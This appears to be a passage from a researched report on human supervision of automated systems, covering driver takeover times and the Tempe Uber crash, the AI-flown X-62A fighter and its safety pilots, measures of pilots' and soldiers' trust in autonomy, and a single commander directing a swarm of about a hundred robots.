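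Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer to that time. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these allowed 2.65 seconds for the takeover and a 6-second buffer. If a request comes very early, drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm.

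### A hand on the wheel is not yet control

Most experiments measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually define this as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. By a measure like this, the Tempe operator may have taken over before the impact, although she had no chance of changing the outcome.

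In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath looked for signs that drivers had also understood the situation. After a very distracting drive, 90% of the drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds and switched off the automation within seven to eight. The same share took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirrors and speedometer, so many were steering for several seconds before they had checked their speed or what was behind them.

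Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control. In a simulator experiment reported in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed about 15 seconds to resume control and 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. These figures are not the minimum time needed to avoid a crash, since a slight wobble in an empty lane may do no harm, but they do mean that a driver who has just taken over temporarily drives worse than one who was driving all along.

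A fast takeover can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fastest takeovers tend to happen in the most urgent situations, where drivers often brake or steer too violently. A designer who tries only to shorten the takeover time could make drivers' responses quicker but dangerous.

### Cars that can stop without help

The slowest drivers matter less if the car can reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own when nobody responds, usually by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, Arizona began requiring companies to declare that cars with nobody inside could do this. It did not require the same declaration for test cars with an operator, so the state was relying on the operator as the fallback.

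UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep to their lane on motorways while the driver does something else, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. When the car reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds before slowing down, but it can start at once after a serious failure. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

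At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop gently. It can prepare that far ahead for a motorway exit on its map, but its sensors may not detect an obstacle 500 metres away. The ten seconds are therefore useful for foreseeable handovers, but the car has to handle sudden hazards itself. The regulation also applies only to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use, so it would not have allowed such a system on the road in Tempe.

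UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers cars whose drivers must keep supervising them, a job closer to the Tempe operator's. It requires the car to warn drivers who look away for about five seconds. The operator's last look down lasted five seconds, so this warning would have come when the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg. It would have helped mainly earlier in the trip, when repeated warnings might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

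In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation, which also covers driverless cars, and sent it for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe, let authorities audit how they manage safety, and report how the cars perform in service.

An automatic stop is safe only if the car's software has correctly identified the situation. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor bump, but the software had not detected the person under the car.

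### Help from a distance

Driverless taxis can also get help from a person in a control centre. Waymo is the largest operator of such taxis in the US. In an unclear situation, such as an unusual road closure, its cars send questions and camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a route but does not normally steer, and the car's software determines whether the car can follow the advice safely.

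Waymo reverses the division of work in Tempe, where the software drove during the easy parts and a person had to take over within seconds when it failed. Waymo's software has to handle the emergencies, and remote assistants answer questions that can wait. They would be a poor choice for an emergency because they have to understand an unfamiliar scene through a video link that may be delayed or fail.

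The weakness of remote assistance is that many cars can need help at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. An average of 25 assistants would then be busy. If something made every car send a request every ten minutes, the company would need 150 assistants, so requests would queue up.

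A similar problem occurred during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that responses were delayed, and the stationary taxis added to the traffic jams. Each stopped car was in little danger, but together they blocked junctions that other people needed, possibly including emergency services.

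### Who answered for the crash

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In August 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge any Uber managers or engineers.

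In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Her name for this pattern comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

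The outcome of the criminal case fits her argument well. Other people had decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, remove the second operator and leave the camera recordings unwatched, but only Vasquez was convicted. Because 18 operators were caught using phones, it is hard to argue that Uber could not have foreseen Vasquez's behaviour.

Elish's idea applies most clearly to operators who could have done little, like the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide and no working identification signal. Vasquez, by contrast, could have braked at any time, had a clear view and had been trained to expect pedestrians. Her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on another device. Either way, she was not watching the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made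 it less severe. She deserved some of the blame, so the better complaint is that no one else was held criminally responsible.

Uber did face some consequences. Arizona suspended its testing, the NTSB criticised it in detail, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. But a company can spread such commercial and reputational losses among many people, while a conviction falls on one person.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to shift some of this responsibility from the driver to a company. Once the relevant parts take effect, a company will have to answer for how a government-authorised self-driving car behaves. The person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but will still have to respond to a request to take over. The immunity would not protect someone supervising an unauthorised prototype, as Vasquez was.

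## The AI-flown X-62A fighter and how pilots' trust is measured

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Since December 2022, AI programs have flown it while safety pilots on board stayed ready to take over, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to do. The flights began under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme started in 2019 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. ACE was about trust as much as flying, and DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat AI (*Air Combat Evolution*).

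### From the simulator to live dogfights

ACE used the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. In August 2020 DARPA had AI agents, programs that choose an aircraft's manoeuvres, fly simulated F-16s against one another. The winner then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five rounds. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), nobody had yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the rules of practice combat. The simulated wins therefore did not show how well an agent would fight while obeying these rules, which human pilots follow by habit.

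AI agents first flew the real X-62A in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), three companies and a university laboratory supplied the agents, which fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone* counts 12 AI flights that month, a count that includes work by the Air Force's own researchers.

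In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres, to build confidence in its safety, and moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official account, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. By then ACE had made 21 flights in the X-62A, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Officials declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot.

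Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A under AI control in May 2024. By December 2025 the Air Force was fitting the aircraft with a new radar and other equipment, according to Defense News' *Radar other upgrades planned for experimental US Air Force AI fighter* (2025). In April 2026, while that work continued, an AI agent used live data from a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, with a T-38 training jet as the target. An agent needs sensors like this to find enemy aircraft, which will not share their positions.

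DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was now flying a standard F-16 in Florida, using a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these jets for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range, partly to prepare for drone wingmen.

### Who controlled what

During the ACE flights, the agent decided where the X-62A went. Two pilots in the cockpit monitored its systems, switched between agents to compare them, and could disconnect the AI at any time. This reversed the roles of pilot and software in Auto GCAS.

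Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, but the ACE agents learned to fly through training, so their behaviour is harder to predict. Kohler explains that the Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in such systems because the risk was high and nobody had an independent means of control. The safety pilots' switch provided that control on the X-62A.

Besides the switch, the X-62A had safety algorithms that the ACE team wrote for the agents, sometimes revising the flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Because the Air Force had used the aircraft for three decades to test unproven control software, it also had monitors that disconnect the experimental software and return control to the safety pilot when the jet exceeds set limits. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Air Force tested further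 rules that keep an agent within limits its users choose.

These automatic limits matter because a pilot's switch is of little use at the closest point of a pass. If 1,200 mph was the speed at which the jets approached each other, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, while drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. A test pilot who is watching for trouble should be much faster, but would still have to act before the jets were that close.

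The safety pilots never used the switch during the dogfights. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA also said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

### Why a flight without a takeover is weak evidence

A takeover happens only if the AI makes a mistake and the pilot notices it and decides to act. A record without takeovers can therefore mean that the AI flew well, that the pilot missed its mistakes, or that the pilot noticed but tolerated them. In the Tempe crash, the driver did not take over until 0.02 seconds before impact.

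Suppose an agent makes a serious error on one flight in ten, and the safety pilots take over for half of these errors. They miss the others or judge them harmless in a practice fight. Takeovers then occur on 5% of flights, and there is a 34% chance of none in 21 flights. A real opponent might exploit the errors that didn't lead to a takeover.

Even if the pilots would have caught every error, 21 error-free flights would only put an upper bound of about 13% per flight on the error rate, by the formula for error-free trials. That calculation also assumes that the same system flew every flight. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. The pilots also changed agents during the tests. Each flight included several trials, which adds evidence, but no single version flew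 all 21 flights.

An agent can also be safe without fighting well. If it flew gently and lost every dogfight, its safety pilots would have no reason to intervene. The win record would help show how well the agent fights, but it remains secret. The 27 intercepts of 2026 are evidence of competence at a real task, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, made a narrower claim that the flights support much better. He told reporters that the purpose was to show "we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft returned from each flight to a team ready to change its software. Whether a pilot should trust one of those agents in a war is a separate question, which ACE studied partly through experiments on the pilots.

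### The trust flights in Iowa

For these experiments, the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory used L-29s, two-seat jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded how the pilot's body responded. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's control inputs, so that the AI appeared to be flying.

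This allowed researchers to study pilots under real g-forces without letting unproven software fly a jet. It also made the test less demanding, since a pilot who knows a colleague is at the controls has less to fear from the AI's mistakes. The colleague could smooth out a bad command before the other pilot noticed anything wrong.

The pilot under study also served as a battle manager. *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes a version in which the pilot directed up to four drones against cruise missiles while the AI agent flew the jet. This second task makes trust easier to observe because every check on the AI takes time away from directing the drones, whereas a pilot with nothing else to do can watch the AI constantly.

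The main published experiment is by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios, each combining a dogfight with the management task. The researchers proposed three signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They validated these signs against the pilots' own reports.

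That comparison is a sensible start, but it uses self-reports as the standard for judging measures that were meant to improve on them. If a pilot claims to trust the AI but keeps checking it, someone still has to decide whether to believe the pilot's report or behavior. Highland and colleagues also left it to future work to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

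*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment on a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before, and the increase alone doesn't show that they had.

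### What it takes to detect overtrust

SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's trust research, defined miscalibrated trust by comparing three probabilities of success: the pilot's own, the agent's, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, takes this definition from Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada.

- Overtrust: pilot's estimate of the agent > pilot's own > agent's actual
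- Undertrust: pilot's estimate of the agent < pilot's own < agent's actual

As with the delegation rule, a misjudgement counts only if it leads to the wrong choice. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights and the agent 70%. A pilot who believes the agent would win 80% is not overtrusting it by this definition, because handing over is still right. The definition works for deciding who flies but not for deciding how closely to watch the agent, because a pilot who expects it to win 80% may check it less often than its 70% win rate warrants.

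Questionnaires and sensors can at best supply the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance of winning. The actual chance has to come from another source, for the same fight and the same version of the software. SoarTech tried to show pilots such a figure on a virtual-reality helmet display, for example a 75% chance of winning within 30 seconds. Taylor reports that the figure was hard to compute and useful only if reliable. Pilots found it useful to see whether they were on the offensive or the defensive, though some wanted this indicator only when they were on the defensive.

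The AI reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers also had to slow its updates to a speed people could follow. Taylor warns that a poor display can lower trust in an agent that is performing well, and that a good display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the agent less.

### Asking, watching and reading the body

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. They advise the Pentagon's testers to aim for calibrated trust, and note that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust. A company could therefore report a high trust score as a success when the buyer should worry that users trust the system too much.

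Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. The best known is a checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements of trust or distrust from 1 to 7, such as that the system is deceptive or that it is reliable. On Kristin Schaefer's scale for robots (2016), people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. Heather Wojton and colleagues' Trust of Automated Systems Test (2020) has nine statements about how well people understand a system and how well it performs.

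A questionnaire is the most direct way to learn what someone believes, including reasons that no sensor could reveal. But people usually answer it after the event, and they may misremember or give the answer they think the researcher wants. The scores are also hard to compare with the machine's competence, since nobody can say what error rate corresponds to a 5 out of 7, though Schaefer's percentages are easier to compare.

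People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. After each trial they completed Jian's checklist.

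The type of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but neither the checklist nor a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology did. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but system monitoring in only 24. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to accept the computer's prompts to switch on the automation.

With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate link between trust and reliance, so it does not show that none exists. Its other null result is a bigger problem for behavioural measures. The aviators used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Logs of their behaviour would have shown accurately how much they relied on it, but not that they adjusted their reliance to its reliability. Perhaps five minutes was too short for them to notice the difference.

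Measuring trust through behaviour is useful because behaviour directly affects the outcome. Researchers can record how often people accept advice, hand over a task, check the machine or take control, and how quickly they respond. *Automating Flight Control* reports that ACE also considered miles per disengagement, a measure from self-driving cars. However, people can take any of these actions for reasons other than trust or distrust.

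In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), thirty people used simulated drones to defend an airspace while an automated teammate defended the neighbouring zone. Each started with $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often in the teammate's zone but did not score significantly higher. Shaw counts interventions as a sign of low trust and concludes that people may rely on automation too little when the stakes are high.

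People may also have stepped in because more was at stake. More enemies got through the automated teammate's zone than through the people's own, so they had some reason to help, and fewer got through overall when the stakes were high. Under the delegation rule, a larger loss can justify stepping in even when someone's opinion of the machine stays the same. A count of interventions therefore reflects both what people believe about the machine and what they stand to lose.

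Gaze is similarly ambiguous in a dogfight. A pilot who looks outside may be checking the AI's flying or looking for the enemy.

Body measures such as heart rate and sweating can be taken continuously without interrupting the pilot. Dideriksen's team used heart signals to rate mental workload from 1 to 10, with 4 to 6 as the best range. But Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis of trust because the measures reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A hard turn raises a pilot's heart rate even if the pilot trusts the AI completely, and a calm pilot may have good reason to be confident or may have stopped paying attention.

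Air combat itself can also change a pilot's physiological readings. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) examined possible causes of a pilot's workload when an autonomous pilot is flying, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. Researchers who want to infer trust from physiological readings have to separate it from such effects, for example by comparing the same manoeuvre under a human and an AI pilot.

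Combining several measures helps most when they can contradict one another. If a pilot reports high trust, rarely checks the AI and does well at the second task, that is fairly good evidence that the pilot relies heavily on the AI. In *Trust in automation measures for aeromedical settings*, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) found several measures that seem suitable for flight but called for tests of how well they work in real operations.

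### The Army's questionnaire for armed robots

The US Army's Armaments Center has tried to build a trust questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. A soldier advancing under a robot's covering fire has more at stake than someone testing software in a laboratory. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that existing scales are too general and are based mostly on answers from civilians or young service members with little experience of soldiers' operations.

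The team consulted experts from the US Military Academy at West Point, including a major and a senior sergeant, to write the questions. Soldiers had to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks where a mistake could kill, such as staying hidden, covering a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and explained their choices in writing. Comparing the AI with a fellow soldier is a good idea, because people make the same comparison when they decide whether to delegate a task.

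The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled the equipment, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
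| Mock battles | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them over three weeks, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Worked with a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone or practised with an armed four-legged robot |

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If a questionnaire measures trust, these groups should match recognisable parts of trust. Three of the four groups made some sense. They covered whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction to the one expected.

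Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They suspect that some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. The analysis may also have included too few people. It used only the virtual battlefield, the mock battles and the engineering exercise, which together involved 67 soldiers, a small group for this method even though some of them answered more than once.

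The team plans to improve the questionnaire. Researchers would then have to show that the revised questions form sensible groups when new soldiers answer them, and that the scores match what soldiers do with the weapon. The team can study that match using recordings of soldiers planning, fighting and reviewing their missions, which it made during a month with them at the mock battles. In 2025 it was still analysing the recordings.

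Researchers also haven't shown that the trust scores depend on how well the weapon performs. The live-fire event could have tested this, because the team assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees. But the event ended when all three drones had broken, and the paper reports no trust scores from it.

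## One commander directing a hundred robots

The safety pilots on the X-62A had one aircraft to watch, whereas DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to have one person direct a swarm of small robots through a town. *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams* (Hendrickson, 2019) gives the goal as swarms of 250 or more robots for small infantry units.

DARPA held six field exercises at military training sites with mock towns, and two main teams brought swarms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's system, which was meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. The most detailed evidence about the commanders comes from the other team's work at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of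 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* That answer depends on how the commander gives orders, because nobody can direct a hundred robots one at a time.

### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise while keeping their performance acceptable. A simple formula estimates it from neglect time (how long a robot can work before it needs attention) and interaction time (how long the person then spends on it).

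number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others. Dividing the time a robot can be left alone by the length of each interaction gives the number of other robots the person can attend to, and adding one includes the first robot. If a robot can be left for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the person can handle 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9 robots.

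But someone who turns to a robot after two minutes away has lost awareness of its situation, as drivers do when a car drives itself. If it takes 15 seconds to work out where the robot is and what it has been doing, each interaction takes 30 seconds, and the number of robots one person can control falls to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

Even these numbers hold only if each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the last. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) point out in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report, that such measures are useful only if the person's attention can be scheduled, which combat often makes impractical. When requests come at irregular times, robots have to queue. Suppose both times in the nine-robot example vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing models. A robot then waits an average of about 28 seconds before the person starts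 to help it. On average, about 6.6 robots are working at any moment, compared with 8 under perfect scheduling, although the person is idle 17% of the time.

Simultaneous failures are worse. If a radio fault stops all nine robots at once, the last one waits two minutes for attention. With 100 robots, the last one would wait almost 25 minutes, longer than the 10 to 20 minutes the OFFSET drones' batteries lasted.

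*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single limit applies to every swarm, because fan-out depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. But the formula shows that a designer can increase the number of robots one person handles by having each order direct a group. If one 15-second order directs twelve robots, a person who can handle nine individual robots can handle nine groups, or 108 robots.

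### Giving orders to groups

Adams's team built its swarm mostly from inexpensive commercial robots, which had different sensors and computers:

| Robot | Type | Approximate price | Equipped to work indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aion Robotics R1 | Wheeled ground robot | $3,600 | Yes |
| 3DR Solo | Drone | $750 | No |
| UVify IFO-S | Drone | $3,900 | Yes |
| ModalAI VOXL M500 | Drone | $2,300 | No |
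| ModalAI Seeker | Drone | $2,700 | Yes |

The robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Some tags had transmitters that could "neutralise" a robot, halting its mission until a simulated medic revived it. Robots could also neutralise hostile tags, though some required several robots to act together. In a typical mission, the robots surveyed the buildings, located an important target and then secured it.

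The commander worked in a nearby building, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could turn, move and enlarge the model with hand controllers, and point at a robot to see its type, battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. Side panels listed the orders in progress and the known hazards, and sounds signalled new threats and lost robots.

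Most orders were tactics, preset behaviours that the commander could start with a single command. When the commander ordered the robots to "Surveil" a building, for example, software could choose nearby robots with suitable cameras. Each robot then planned its own route. Other tactics were to cordon off an area, follow another robot or explore a building's interior. Before a mission, the team also combined tactics into a multi-phase plan, and the commander could start each phase with one signal. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

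On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors, the commander launched a plan of eight tactics meant to send out all 91 physical robots. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them went out, many of them more than once.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. The researchers added a figure for visual workload and combined the five into a score out of 100. They counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

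Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload, for a total of about half an hour. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve measured shifts, and no estimate was low enough to count as underload.

Overload was more common than average in difficult periods. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% in the rest of that shift. Many robots had got in each other's way over the launch area, and hostile tags had neutralised others. The commander was trying to free the blocked robots, work out which returning robots had been neutralised, and send out more.

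The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It happened after the radio network had failed repeatedly, while the commander was trying to give orders to about 30 simulated robots through a malfunctioning system, not while a large swarm was in action. The number of robots is therefore a poor guide to how busy their commander will be.

The overload figure could be too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual score was an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That fixed average could make the figure too low, because it cannot rise when a commander has too much to look at, which may be the main danger in this job. The researchers also think stress inflated the physical scores, which would make the figure too high. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its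 good readings.

Only two people commanded the swarm. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. The study shows that such experts can do the job, but not how many soldiers could learn it or how long that would take. It also measured how busy the commanders were, but had no comparable measure of how often they made wrong decisions.

The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying, because it includes simulated ones. When one person commanded alone and the researchers measured workload, the swarm had at most 93 physical robots. The simulated robots that brought the total above 100 were easier to manage because they could not block one another. Four of the twelve measured shifts were entirely simulated, because rain had kept the team in a hotel conference room. Both commanders worked together to direct the largest physical swarm, which had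 140 robots.

Other team members also helped the commanders by changing batteries, reviving neutralised drones, watching for danger on the ground and running the software that distributed orders. The exercise tested whether one person could command the swarm with this help, which is a much narrower question than whether one person could operate it alone.

### What a group commander can no longer check

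A fighter pilot directing one or a few drones can consider each aircraft separately. A swarm commander approves a goal, such as searching a building, and lets software choose the robots, their routes and most of their actions. The commander may be in the loop for the order but at most on the loop for each robot's actions.

At Fort Campbell, the commander saw an icon wherever a robot reported a tag, but no images from the robots' cameras. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, the network had limited capacity and robots often lost contact. Indoors, the robots had no contact at all.

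This worked because software could easily recognise the printed code on each tag and look up its meaning, which could then trigger the robot's response. Real people and weapons do not carry such codes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors, or showed how confident it was, might add to the commander's workload. The study therefore does not show that one person could check a hundred robots' judgements about who is an enemy.

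The map could also be wrong. One commander recalled that the team was "flying blind" at times, giving orders when position data was at least half a minute out of date. In strong wind on 17 November, 3DR Solo drones began falling from the sky almost as soon as a mission started. Teammates were asking for the drones to be called back, but the commander was not receiving position data and could not give orders until it was restored.

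Group command works well only while the commander can trust the software to choose robots. In one early shift, the software would assign physical drones to tasks meant for simulated ones. The commander had to select the simulated drones one by one, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. Both commanders said that choosing individual robots added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

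A small number of exceptions can use up the time that group orders save. If each of 108 robots needed individual help only once an hour, and each interaction took 30 seconds, including the time the commander needs to regain awareness, this help would take up 54 minutes of every hour. Adding a second commander is one remedy, but it also creates work. When two commanders shared the swarm, one felt that the workload had fallen, but the other felt that it had risen because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary between their areas.

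Hendrickson quotes the researcher Michael Lewis, who wrote in 2013 of a growing asymmetry "between what we can command and what we can comprehend". Preset tactics increase what a person can command, but helping that person understand the result is a separate design problem.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a three-level model of what an interface should show about an "agent", meaning a robot or a planning program. They based the levels on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness.

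| Level | What the interface shows | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Flying to the school by the north road |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | The south road is shorter but has power lines |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty | Arrival in four minutes, if the wind does not increase |

Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry might not need all three, only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They expect transparency to improve correct reliance (accepting the agent's good suggestions and rejecting its bad ones), but not necessarily to raise trust.

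The OFFSET interface mostly provided level 1 information, such as each robot's task, battery and planned route. Showing all three levels for a hundred robots would overwhelm the commander, so the model is probably more practical to apply to a program that plans for the whole group.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested it on such a program. Participants directed simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with only level 1 shown, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

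The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants made better choices as transparency increased. Barnes and colleagues report that both misuse and disuse fell at the two higher transparency settings, so the improvement did not come simply from accepting the agent's plan more often or less often. Participants' workload and response times did not increase.

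Trust also rose with transparency, but the agent was equally reliable at every setting, so the drop in both kinds of error is the more useful result. The experiment cannot show whether transparency keeps people checking an agent that rarely fails, because this one was wrong so often. Chen and Barnes also helped develop the model and run this test of it.

Level 3 in this experiment combined predictions with uncertainty. A follow-up by Kimberly Stowers and others separated the two. Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty improved people's choices, especially their rejection of wrong plans, but this time trust did not rise significantly.

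### A robot squad member

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an Army simulator study, gave less encouraging results. Forty-five students, in three groups of 15, watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers. The first group saw the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw areas that could help or harm the robot, such as rough ground or places exposed to shelling. The third saw predictions and uncertainty as well.

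Trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7 on one questionnaire, and fell slightly in the other two groups. The difference between the groups' changes was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a second questionnaire showed no such effect. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also asked the students questions during the mission to test their understanding of what was happening. On the questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined statistical test found a difference between the groups, but no single question showed one, and the group with the most information had the lowest average. This gives little support to the idea that each added level of information improves awareness. The study also could not measure whether the students relied on the robot correctly, because they watched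 it without accepting or rejecting its decisions.

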